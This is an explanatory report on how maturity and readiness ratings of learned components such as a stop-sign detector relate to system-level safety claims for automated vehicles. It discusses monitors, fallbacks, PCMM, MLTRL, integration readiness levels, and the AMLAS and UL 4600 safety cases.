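# Component ratings and system-level safety claims for learned perception and control

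## Components, systems and safety credit

Automated vehicles use machine learning to interpret sensor data and, in some designs, to choose how to steer and brake. A learned component, such as an object detector or a steering policy, is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Assessors can judge a component by itself and give it a maturity rating, which grades the quality of its development and evidence. They can also judge the whole vehicle, where the component works alongside operating limits, other sensors, monitors and emergency manoeuvres. Someone with a component rating still has to work out what they can claim about the vehicle based on it.

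Regulators assess the safety of the vehicle as a whole. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved its first rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as centred on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The rules are still pending, although UN News expected them to take effect within about a month. A notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the treaty's parties six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect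 if more than a fifth of them do.

### From camera to brakes

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vehicle detects a road sign and brakes for it. A video camera delivers a frame, which in standard high definition holds more than six million numbers. Software evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image. In every frame, the object detector then draws a box around each thing it finds and labels each box, for example "car" or "stop sign". Engineers train the detector on images that people have labelled by hand, rather than writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. They adjust its parameters until its outputs closely match the labels, aiming for a detector that also works on images outside the training set.

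The detections go to a tracker, which Paterson and colleagues call an object database. It combines results from successive frames with data from other sensors to estimate where each object is and where it is heading. It can hold only a limited number of objects, so it merges some and discards others. A miss in one frame may therefore be harmless, but a sign detected in too few frames may never reach the planner.

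The planner decides what the vehicle should do. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) uses a simple hand-written planner. It places each detected object on the road, keeps those that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and works out the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres short of the most pressing one. A rule for stop signs would aim for the stop line instead. The planner then chooses whether to keep speed, decelerate or brake hard, and the brakes carry out the command.

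With this planner, a detection error affects the vehicle only if it changes the command, and a better detection can make the command worse. In one recorded street scene, a higher-resolution image let Cong and Luong's detector find a bus that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the software estimated its position incorrectly from the image, and the planner braked hard. It is harder for a planner to compensate when the detector misses an obstacle in the vehicle's path. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that a planner cannot reliably avoid obstacles that the detector missed or misplaced unless it becomes so cautious that it drives badly.

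The component that chooses the action can also be learned. A learned controller or planner takes in images or a list of detected objects and outputs a steering angle, a braking command or a path. Cong and Luong tested one that receives the same kind of object list as their braking rule and predicts where the vehicle will most likely be at each future moment. Learned perception can instead feed a conventional controller. In the cruise-control example of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), two neural networks estimate the lane and the distance to the car in front, and a controller computes steering, throttle and brake from those estimates. Learned perception and learned control need different tests. A detector's output can be checked against a right answer in each frame, such as whether a sign is present. Many steering angles are acceptable at a given moment, and whether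 one was good may depend on what happens over the next few seconds.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a loop of four interacting parts: a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics, which determine what the sensor picks up next. In open-loop testing, the component receives recorded inputs, so its mistakes have no effect on what follows. In closed-loop testing, its outputs change what it receives next, as when the vehicle brakes and the camera's next frame shows a different view.

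Results from the two kinds of test can disagree. Cong and Luong scored most of their cases one decision at a time, with the scene held fixed. They also ran simulations in which the vehicle drove on for eight seconds. In 70 of these, the change of detector setting altered the safety score. The eight-second and one-step results were in the same direction in 57 percent of those 70 simulations, with a confidence interval from about 40 to 73 percent, which is not clearly better than chance.

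### The stop-sign vehicle

The example throughout is a vehicle that must stop at stop signs. It detects them with a camera and has no stored map of their locations, so the planner receives no information about a sign that the detector misses. A second program uses the same camera's image to estimate how far ahead the view is clear. If that distance falls too low, the vehicle stops in its lane and stays there.

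The vehicle also has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among the restrictions an ODD may contain. The example vehicle drives on town roads by day. Its ODD excludes fog thick enough to hide a sign until the vehicle is too close to stop for it.

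In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside the system. Here the main hazard is that the vehicle enters a junction without halting at the stop sign, which leads to a loss if another car is crossing. The detector's failure to see the sign is a possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself. Worn brakes or a planner that reacts late could also cause it, and Leveson and Thomas warn that an analysis that starts from component failures tends to overlook the less obvious causes. A second hazard is that the vehicle stops where other drivers do not expect it to. Paterson and colleagues note that false detections of stop signs raise the chance of rear-end collisions.

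Each hazard implies a safety requirement, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. For example, the vehicle must halt at every stop sign that applies to it. This requirement applies to the vehicle as a whole. To derive a requirement for the detector, engineers analyse how the detector contributes to the hazard and allocate it a share of the vehicle's requirement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this procedure for every learned component in a system. Published frameworks cover both levels. AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues present, is a method for building a safety case for the learned component, and the standard UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product.

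The European regulation distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault. It gives missed detections and fog as examples of the second kind. A detector can miss a sign in fog while all its circuits work correctly, so hardware diagnostics will not find the miss.

### Monitor, fallback and credit

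The software that checks visibility is a runtime monitor, a part that watches the learned component or its surroundings during operation and raises an alarm when the component's output should not be trusted. The in-lane stop is the fallback, the action the system takes after an alarm or a fault. European law calls this manoeuvre a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and the stable, stationary state in which it ends a "minimal risk condition". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) counts the corrective action as part of the monitor. Separating the monitor from the fallback is more useful here because each can fail while the other works.

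Ferreira and colleagues argue that even a detector that has passed its tests needs a monitor, because camera images vary in so many ways that nobody can validate a detector over its complete ODD. The detector's own confidence score cannot serve as the alarm, since a neural network can be wrong and highly confident at once. They also caution that how unusual an input is does not reliably show whether it is dangerous. In the stop-sign vehicle, a monitor that checks visibility will raise an alarm in fog even when the detector is working well, and it will stay silent on a clear morning when the detector misses a sign for some other reason.

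Suppose the engineers now argue that their detector can be allowed to perform worse in fog because the monitor will detect the fog and the vehicle will stop. They are asking for credit, which is the reduction in claimed risk, or in the demand placed on a component, that an architectural mitigation justifies. An architectural mitigation is any arrangement of other parts, such as a monitor, a redundant channel or a fallback, meant to keep a component's failure from causing harm. To justify credit here, the monitor must raise the alarm when the detector fails, and early enough for the vehicle to stop. Stopping must also be safer than driving on, which is doubtful on a road where following traffic cannot see a stationary vehicle until late.

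Fog can thus defeat the detector and the fallback at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The monitor is also exposed because it uses the detector's camera. A bank of fog around the sign, with clear road in front of it, could hide the sign while the overall view still looked acceptable. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aviation incident in which a malfunctioning battery also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing valves and fans, so the smoke could not be vented properly. Giving the aircraft credit for smoke removal would have meant relying on equipment that the same malfunction disabled.

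### The same detector in two vehicles

The stop-sign detector could be installed unchanged in a slow shuttle with a laser scanner, which can detect crossing traffic whether or not the camera has found the sign, or in a fast car with no second sensor. Its maturity rating would be the same in both vehicles because the training data, test results and development records are the same, but the risk would be higher in the car.

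Suppose the shuttle travels at 15 km/h and the car at 60 km/h, and both take half a second to react and then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, so the shuttle needs about 4 metres to stop and the car 43. If the camera can resolve the sign from 60 metres and takes ten frames a second, the shuttle's detector has some 130 frames to find the sign before braking must begin, while the car's has ten. The car also carries sixteen times as much kinetic energy per kilogram into any collision. The extra frames help the shuttle only against intermittent misses, since mud on the sign could make the detector miss it in all 130. In that case the shuttle will run the sign, but the laser scanner still offers some protection against a collision.

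Cong and Luong switched a real detector from low-resolution to high-resolution images and scored the effect on two downstream systems, their braking rule and the learned planner. The switch changed both scores in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one system and harmed the other. This shows that nobody can tell from the detector alone whether a change to it is an improvement. The figures don't show how much the accident risks of two vehicles would differ, because the scores are for single decisions and the planner's score measures distance from the recorded drive, which is a poor stand-in for safety.

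Paterson and colleagues state without qualification that a safety claim about a learned component holds only for a given system, role, environment and set of hazards. The same limit applies to component metrics designed for safety. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 that rates object and lane detection together by how they affect safety, but warns that the score cannot guarantee the safety of a vehicle.

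A component's rating also cannot establish that a system is safe, because a system-level failure can occur when every part meets its specification. Such a failure is a hazardous behaviour that tests of the component alone would not reveal. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which depend on them, stayed shut. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. The fast car could fail in a similar way. Its detector might find the sign as early as its specification requires, but its tracker might wait, as designed, for several frames to agree before accepting the sign. By then the car could be too close to stop.

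### What system tests seldom reach

Testing only the complete vehicle is a poor substitute for rating its components, because most driving does little to test the detector. Cong and Luong tested their change of resolution with two published planners on 1,440 recorded traffic situations. It altered the safety score in 45 situations for one planner and in 5 for the other. In the rest, the score was the same at either setting, so a tester watching only the score would have learned nothing about the difference. This evidence is indirect, because a change of resolution is milder than a rare failure, but a rare failure should be even harder to encounter by chance. Some failures also don't affect the test result when they occur. If a vehicle runs a stop sign at an empty junction and completes its trip, a test that counts collisions records a success.

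A component test can focus on difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues want the images for the final check of a detector to over-represent realistic conditions that are likely to cause problems, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in low light. A vehicle might drive for months without meeting that combination, but a test team can assemble a large set of such images, altering existing photographs where real ones are lacking. However, the share of signs the detector misses in such a set is a poor guide to the share the vehicle will miss on the road, because the set is deliberately harder.

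Paterson and colleagues increase the fog in test images step by step until the detector no longer meets its requirement. In the system argument for the stop-sign vehicle, engineers can use that fog level as the point by which the visibility monitor must already have raised its alarm.

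## Reading a maturity rating of a learned component

A supplier might deliver the stop-sign detector with a rating of "level 3". On a scale that Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, devised for simulations, level 3 is the highest grade and implies that independent reviewers have assessed nearly all the work. On a common readiness scale for machine learning, level 3 means that the code is good enough for a prototype. A buyer therefore has to find out which scale the supplier used, what the assessors scored and which application they had in mind.

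### Six scores for a simulation

The Sandia scale is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) set out in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*. They wrote it for large programs that solve physical equations to predict how an engineered system will behave. Assessors score six elements of the work:

- how faithfully the model represents the system's geometry
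- how faithfully it represents the physics
- code verification, which checks that the program is correct
- solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in the results
- validation, which compares the results with experiments
- uncertainty, including which inputs cause most of it

Each element receives a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the team relies on judgement and experience. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 requires some formal assessment backed by significant evidence, and level 3 requires independent review of essentially everything. Assessors can give fractional scores, such as 1.5 for an element that only partly meets the description of level 2. They may not score validation or uncertainty more than two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because agreement with an experiment means little if the program contains errors. If nobody has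 estimated the numerical error, validation cannot score above 2.

This procedure takes context into account twice. Before scoring, the assessors specify the system and the environment it must work in, because a validation experiment counts for more the closer it is to the intended application. After scoring, the project team decides what level each element needs. In a worked example, Oberkampf and colleagues score the six elements 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, where the required levels are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The widest gap is in the last element, uncertainty, which scores 0 but needs a 3.

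Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately kept the scores separate from the requirements. Requirements change with budgets, schedules and how much risk the decision maker will accept, and they thought a score that mixed these with the quality of the work would be hard to interpret. They state that the PCMM does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough or whether the engineered system meets its requirements. Even the validation score measures how thoroughly the team checked the model's accuracy, not how accurate the model turned out to be. A team could therefore test its detector thoroughly, find that it misses one stop sign in five, and still earn a 3 for validation. Similarly, an accurate model can describe a system that is "grossly lacking in performance, safety, or reliability".

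NASA has a comparable scheme, NASA-STD-7009, whose current version is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA, March 2024). *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists its main subjects as data traceability, verification, validation, technical review and process management. According to the vendor page *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* (Validas), the standard has 43 mandatory requirements and grades evidence from 0, for insufficient, to 4. The requirements depend on context, since projects can tailor them to the risk attached to the simulation's results. The top grade for validation requires the model's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system, so unlike a PCMM score of 3, it gives some information about accuracy. NASA (2026) has added guidance on artificial intelligence models to the standard's accompanying handbook.

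### From simulations to learned models

A stop-sign detector has no equations to solve, so two of the PCMM's elements, code verification and solution verification, do not apply unchanged. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024), from Sandia, proposes a revised set of elements. Representation of geometry becomes representation of data, because a learned model's credibility depends on its training data. Physics becomes "domain awareness", which covers any known fact about the subject that the model should be consistent with. The paper adds explainability because machine learning researchers rely on it to build trust. Validation and uncertainty transfer most easily, while Acquesta describes the evaluation of code and solutions as one of the hardest elements to define.

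Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* phrases the six elements as questions, such as whether the training and test data are representative. The table applies these questions to the stop-sign detector, with invented scores.

| Element | What an assessor might look for in the stop-sign detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | Images that cover the roads, light and weather in the ODD | 2 |
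| Domain awareness | Respect for known facts, such as that a sign looks larger as the car approaches | 1 |
| Code correctness | Tested software, including the steps that clean and shrink the image | 2 |
| Explainability | Evidence of which parts of an image lead to a detection | 1 |
| Validation | Agreement with human labels on images kept out of training | 2 |
| Uncertainty | Known sources of error, and which of them the team could reduce | 1 |

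The table shows that, for daytime driving on town roads with this camera, assessors found formal testing against held-out images but only an informal study of uncertainty. Readers cannot get a miss rate from the table and need the test results behind the validation score for that. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues describe a later version of the PCMM as a tool for eliciting expert judgement, and each score is a judgement of that kind.

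The scores have to be reported with the application they were given for. A supplier that sells the detector for both the slow shuttle and the fast car may provide the same table of scores with each, but an assessor following the PCMM would reassess the validation score for the car. Tests on images of signs 10 metres away would be relevant to the shuttle, which can stop in 4 metres, but would reveal little about the car, which must detect the sign from more than 43 metres away. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) gives the application more prominence. Its 16 recommendations include specifying the domain where the model will be used and validating the model against requirements specific to its purpose, whereas in the PCMM the comparison with requirements comes after scoring.

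*A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) defines maturity levels for the explainability element. At level 0, the team offers no explanation of the model's outputs. At level 1 it offers some, and at level 2 it must also assess whether the explanations are sound, since an explanation only approximates what the model does. Level 3 requires comprehensive explanations and reviewers from outside the institution. A team that uses a model whose workings people cannot follow must also justify choosing it over a simpler one, partially at level 1 and rigorously at level 3.

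Goode and colleagues follow the PCMM in checking whether a team has met each requirement, without prescribing a method. The scale therefore stays usable when techniques change, which matters in a field that has no agreed standards for explanations. It also means two detectors rated at level 2 may have gone through quite different tests.

Most of Sandia's work concerns scientific machine learning, in which a learned model replaces or corrects a simulation, so rating a road-sign detector in this way stretches that work beyond its main purpose. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) is a closer precedent, a project that used the PCMM to guide the assessment of a classifier for measured signals. Goode and colleagues leave open whether their levels would suit machine learning in general, and they were still developing the levels when they presented the work. *Evaluating the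 Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025), a later poster, also covers only scientific models.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) grade how far a technology has progressed from idea to daily use. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts them from NASA's scale for spacecraft technology. Levels 0 to 2 cover research, ending with experiments in a simulated setting. Engineers write prototype code at level 3 and try the technology on real data from a possible application at level 4. By level 5 it is a capability that other teams can build on, and at level 6 engineers bring the code up to product standard. They integrate the technology with existing systems at level 7, demonstrate its final form under the expected conditions at level 8, and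 deploy it at level 9.

A panel reviews the work at the end of each level and either passes it or lists what is missing. Research colleagues sit on the early panels, and product managers and other stakeholders join later. The team records the level on a card, together with the assumptions behind it. Lavin and colleagues show the card for a program that analyses images of brain tissue, which was then at level 4. One stated assumption is that the images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. The stop-sign detector's card would likewise name the camera and its position on the vehicle, so a buyer who planned to mount the camera elsewhere would know that the level no longer applied.

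An MLTRL rating reflects some testing beyond the component in isolation, which critics sometimes say component ratings lack. At level 7, the team runs critical scenarios from the intended use and compares successive versions of the model on a fixed dataset. It also checks relations that should hold between outputs, for example that the model still detects a stop sign when the image is slightly darker. At level 8, the team can run the new model alongside the live system without letting it act, and it stress-tests the system as a whole. Any change to a deployed component returns it to level 7 or earlier.

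A component proven in one system also starts at a lower level when a team reuses it in another. Lavin and colleagues say that a team with an off-the-shelf object recogniser could begin at level 3 and then test it on the team's own data. They describe a recycling app that reused an existing recogniser and began at level 4, and they report that many problems arise when developers combine parts that others validated separately. By the same reasoning, a detector rated level 9 in the shuttle should not start at level 9 in the fast car.

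For the review at level 7, Lavin and colleagues recommend a checklist such as the ML Test Score, which a Google team published in 2017. It scores tests in four areas: data and features, model development, infrastructure, and monitoring of the running system. One test checks that the software computes the same values in use as in training. If the vehicle shrank its camera images differently from the training software, the detector could perform worse on the road than in any of its tests. The checklist addresses context by covering the software around the model and the live data that reach it, but it does not include a hazard analysis.

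Reviewers at level 8 go through the product requirements one by one, so the requirements determine how much of the vehicle the rating covers. If one requirement is that the vehicle must stop at every stop sign, the review has to include evidence that it does. But if the requirements cover only the share of signs the detector finds, the component can pass without anyone checking whether the vehicle stops in time.

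Monitoring at level 9, as Lavin and colleagues use the term, means that engineers log the model's inputs and outputs, look for gradual changes and retrain when necessary. It is easy to confuse with the stop-sign vehicle's runtime monitor, which checks visibility and has to stop the vehicle while it is driving into fog. A level 9 log might show after a month that the detector does badly in fog.

### The vehicle with and without its monitor

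Under MLTRL, a multi-part system has the level of its lowest part. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022), the peer-reviewed version, includes the same rule. For the stop-sign vehicle, assume the detector is at level 7 and the planner, which also carries out the in-lane stop, is at level 8. Without the monitor, the vehicle is at level 7. Adding a monitor at level 9 leaves it at 7, and adding one at level 4 lowers it to 4. The team could then raise the rating from 4 to 7 by removing the immature monitor, even if that left the vehicle with no protection in fog.

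The rule is a sensible guide to whether a system is ready to ship. If the vehicle relies on its monitor, an unfinished monitor ought to delay the release. An immature monitor can also do damage, since each false alarm stops the vehicle in its lane. But readiness and risk are different. A rough monitor that catches half of the dangerous fog could lower the risk well before it is finished. A polished monitor might do little to lower the risk, because it might raise alarms only when the detector is working anyway.

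The lowest-part rule assumes that a system, like a chain, fails when any part fails. Oberkampf and colleagues argue against averaging PCMM scores by comparing it to averaging the strengths of a chain's links to find its breaking strength. When a system has a monitor and a fallback that takes over if a component fails, the lowest component rating is a poor guide to whether the system will fail.

The PCMM has no element for mitigations either. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining the scores of several subsystems, but they expect managers to insist, so they suggest reporting the minimum, average and maximum together if that happens. The detector's scores in the table above give 1, 1.5 and 2. If the monitor scored 3 on every element, the combined figures would be 1, 2.25 and 3. Adding the monitor would raise the average by half, even though nobody has checked whether it sounds the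 alarm when the detector misses a sign.

In MLTRL, a mitigation might count only in the risk that the team calculates for each requirement, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's importance on a scale from 1 to 10. If the requirement is that the vehicle halts at every sign, a monitor that stops the vehicle in thick fog should reduce the probability of failure. The calculation helps the team decide what to test, but it does not change the lowest-part rule. Lavin and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the size of the reduction. They recommend passing uncertainty estimates from each component to the next, but acknowledge that no general method exists for doing so in complex systems.

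Another approach is to rate the safeguard separately. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, rates how well a product achieves each of 40 capabilities on a scale from 0 to 3. A separate evidence level records the basis for each rating, so a strong safeguard that the developer has only described gets a 3 with weak evidence. A safeguard that is available but switched off in the released product gets at most a 1. With these two rules, a buyer of the stop-sign vehicle would learn whether the monitor is active in this model of car and whether anyone has run it. The buyer would still not learn how many of the detector's misses the monitor covers, which is the number needed to calculate credit.

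### Scoring the interfaces

Barbedienne and colleagues examined five schemes for rating simulations, including the PCMM and NASA's standard, and concluded that all five suit single models. When engineers connect several models, errors that are acceptable in each can add up to an unacceptable error in the result, and none of the five schemes includes a systematic way to deal with this. The study was about simulations, but errors can add up in the same way across the parts of a vehicle.

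Systems engineers in the defence industry responded to a similar gap with Integration Readiness Levels (IRLs), which rate the connection between two parts. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009), in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition*, describe nine levels. For the link from the visibility monitor to the planner, they would mean roughly the following:

- Levels 1 to 3: engineers have chosen a connection, the monitor can influence the planner through it, and the planner can interpret what it receives.
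- Level 4: the value that arrives is the value the monitor sent, and a mechanism checks this.
- Levels 5 and 6: the parts can start, manage and end the exchange, and they agree on the content and units of each message.
- Level 7: the link meets its requirements for performance and reliability, for example that an alarm arrives early enough for the vehicle to stop.
- Levels 8 and 9: the link has worked in a demonstration of the whole system, and then in service.

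According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations never got past level 3, because the engineers assumed that two parts able to exchange data were fully integrated. Earlier research had applied the levels to past projects, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric. In these projects, the levels showed weak integration where older measures had missed the cause. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what had gone wrong before they rated the projects. Sauser and colleagues also surveyed 33 experts from government and industry on which criteria matter at each level. The survey shows what practitioners consider important, but it can't show that systems with higher levels fail less often.

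For the stop-sign vehicle, a level 7 review examines the connection between the detector and the tracker, which component ratings do not cover. The review should catch a tracker that waits for too many frames, if someone has written a requirement for the total time from camera to brakes.

Sauser and colleagues intended engineers to combine IRLs with technology readiness levels in a rating of the whole system, the System Readiness Level (SRL). In the usual calculation, engineers divide every level by 9 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of part *i* is

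*S*ᵢ = (1/*m*ᵢ) Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ*T*ⱼ

Here *T*ⱼ is the readiness of part *j*, *I*ᵢⱼ is the readiness of the connection between *i* and *j*, and *m*ᵢ is the number of parts in the sum. The sum includes every part connected to *i*, plus *i* itself, with *I*ᵢᵢ = 1. The system's score is the average over all its parts.

If the detector is at level 7, the planner at level 8 and the connection between them at level 7, the detector's score is (7/9 + 7/9 × 8/9)/2, or 0.73. The planner's score is 0.75, and the vehicle's is 0.74. The monitor connects only to the planner, because it works from the camera image and exchanges nothing with the detector.

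| Stop-sign vehicle | Lowest-part level | System Readiness Level |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 7 | 0.74 |
| Monitor at level 9, connection at level 9 | 7 | 0.84 |
| Monitor at level 4, connection at level 4 | 4 | 0.57 |

A good monitor now raises the result, which it could not do under the lowest-part rule, but only because it is a mature part with a mature connection. An equally mature sensor that tells the planner whether the doors are closed would also give a score of 0.84, because the formula does not represent the monitor's purpose. Safety depends on whether the monitor's alarms coincide with the detector's misses, but an IRL describes a connection through which data pass. No data pass between the monitor and the detector, so their relationship has no score.

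The score also does not reflect common-cause failures, for the same reason. If the calculation includes the camera at level 9, with level 9 connections to both the detector and the monitor, the vehicle scores 0.89. Giving the monitor its own equally mature camera would end the two components' dependence on a single camera, but it raises the score only to 0.90, and only because the average then includes one more mature part.

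Multiplying and averaging readiness levels is also questionable, because the levels are ranks and the arithmetic assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The combined scale can reveal neglected interfaces, but it measures a monitor's contribution no better than the ratings that go into it do.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still worth having because they take less work than a safety case, which has to start from the hazards of the whole vehicle. Oberkampf and colleagues want someone with detailed knowledge of each element to score it, but they note that one project manager can sometimes complete the whole PCMM table. Filling it in is also useful because the assessors they worked with were often unfamiliar with many of its concepts, and sharing the results started discussions between developers and customers that would not otherwise have taken place.

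A common scale also lets people compare work from different sources. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* reviewed published systems and placed them on one adapted NASA scale that runs from basic research to routine clinical use. It separately recorded how far each study dealt with integration into clinical practice, so a high readiness level could not hide a lack of planning for the operating room. In industry, SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) recommends a credibility level as a link between the managers who make decisions and the engineers who run simulations. Lavin and colleagues report a similar use in a project that detects meteors with a network of cameras. Its developers had to fit learned components into older infrastructure that partner organisations had built, and the levels gave everyone the same measure of progress.

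Comparisons between suppliers call for more caution. Barbedienne and colleagues found that the schemes they examined depend largely on what developers report about themselves, with few means of checking it, which they consider a significant weakness when the model comes from an outside supplier. A buyer can reduce the problem by asking for the evidence behind each score and the names of the reviewers. The scale's intended users also matter. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) has five levels, and the level expected of a system depends on its importance to the business. Its developers believe it will suit most large organisations that have no safety-critical applications, so its top level would be weak support for a safety claim about a component that helps to stop a car.

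The best argument for ratings may be that they expose missing work while there is still time to do it. Swiler and Knupp's *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* describes setting a target level for each element according to the application, comparing it with the level achieved, and using the gaps to decide where to spend money and effort. This works before a complete vehicle exists. In the table for the stop-sign detector, uncertainty scored 1. If the project needs a 2, the engineers can look at the evidence behind the 1, find that nobody has measured how the detector's misses increase as fog thickens, and schedule the measurement before they choose the visibility at which the monitor must raise its alarm.

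## Stating the safety claim under AMLAS and UL 4600

After measuring how the stop-sign detector's misses increase in fog, engineers must still state what they claim and under what conditions the claim holds. They can't just claim that the detector is safe, because the same detector carries different risks in the shuttle and in the car. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, leads to a claim about the learned component, while UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, leads to one about the whole vehicle and anything else its safety depends on.

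Safety engineers often draw these arguments as trees in a standard notation called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence such as test results is at the bottom. Boxes at the side hold the context, which defines what the claim refers to, and the assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving. AMLAS provides partly completed trees that a team completes with its own component and documents.

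### The claim for the detector

The top claim in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. Paterson and colleagues keep this claim in the 2025 journal paper. For the detector in the fast car, the top of the tree might read as follows:

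- Claim: the detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements on town roads by day, outside thick fog.
- Environment: a description of those roads, their signs and the weather.
- System: a description of the camera, tracker, planner, brakes and visibility monitor, and how they connect.
- Component: a description of the detector's job, inputs and outputs.
- Allocated requirements: for example, how far away the detector must find a sign, and in what share of frames.
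- Assumption: the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have identified the right requirements for the detector.

If the supplier also sells the detector for the shuttle, the shuttle needs its own argument, because the system description and the requirements change even though the wording of the claim barely does.

Hawkins and colleagues leave checking the assumption outside AMLAS and say that the safety case for the overall system should justify it with a full argument and evidence. Suppose the car's engineers assumed dry roads and required the detector to find each sign from at least 45 metres away, slightly more than the 43 metres the car needs to stop from 60 km/h. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 55 metres. If the detector finds the sign at 45 metres, the car will stop about 10 metres past the line, even though the detector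 met its requirement and the AMLAS argument contains no mistake of its own.

Engineers can also use other parts of the system to justify less demanding requirements for the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from parts that do not use machine learning may reduce the burden on the learned component. They also want the allocation to reflect human oversight and its known problems, such as people's tendency to trust automation too much. Engineers can therefore take credit for a mitigation before anyone has trained a model. If the car's engineers leave thick fog out of the detector's requirements because the monitor will stop the vehicle, then lowering the vehicle's estimated risk on account of the monitor would count the same benefit twice. Noting beside each requirement which mitigation it relies on would prevent this.

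### From requirements to a tested model

The first of the six stages in AMLAS sets up the claim and its context. In stage 2, engineers translate the allocated requirements into measures they can test a model against. These must cover both performance and robustness, which is how well the model copes with changes such as rain or glare. Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the translated requirements, is then used to check that the translation left out nothing important.

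Stage 3 concerns the data, which must be relevant to the vehicle, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign and complete in the conditions they cover. In stage 4, the developers train candidate models, log their decisions and choose a model using an internal test set. Stage 5 tests the chosen model on verification data that people independent of the developers have collected and managed. Engineers can sometimes add a mathematical proof, for example that small changes to an image cannot change the label, but Paterson and colleagues say the techniques do not yet work on networks as large as many used in industry. Stage 6 covers deployment. Findings at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

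Much of this work would also earn a detector a good maturity rating. But in AMLAS each result supports a particular claim, so a reviewer can trace it through the detector's requirements to a vehicle hazard. In a maturity rating, a test set can score highly for data quality without being linked to any hazard.

### When the detector goes into the car

A detector that passed its tests on the developers' computers can perform worse in a vehicle. One cause, according to Paterson and colleagues, is software for small on-board computers that stores the model's parameters at lower precision. Before deployment, the team writes a deployment assumptions log, which lists what has to remain true for the earlier evidence to hold. The log covers the on-board computer, the sensors, the supporting software and the inputs the detector is likely to receive, and it records how the vehicle will recognise that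 the detector is operating outside its safe limits. For the car, one entry might state that the camera is the same model as the one that took the training images.

The team then compares the real platform with the log and runs integration tests. In the 2025 worked example, this means repeating the verification tests on the on-board hardware to check that the detector still meets its requirements at the lower precision.

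In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues have the team test the integrated system in realistic scenarios, such as stopping at a red light, and judge the results against the system's safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues instead place system-level testing outside AMLAS. A supplier that reports completing stage 6 may therefore have driven a vehicle through a series of junctions, or may only have rerun image tests on a different computer. Buyers should ask which version of the method the supplier followed.

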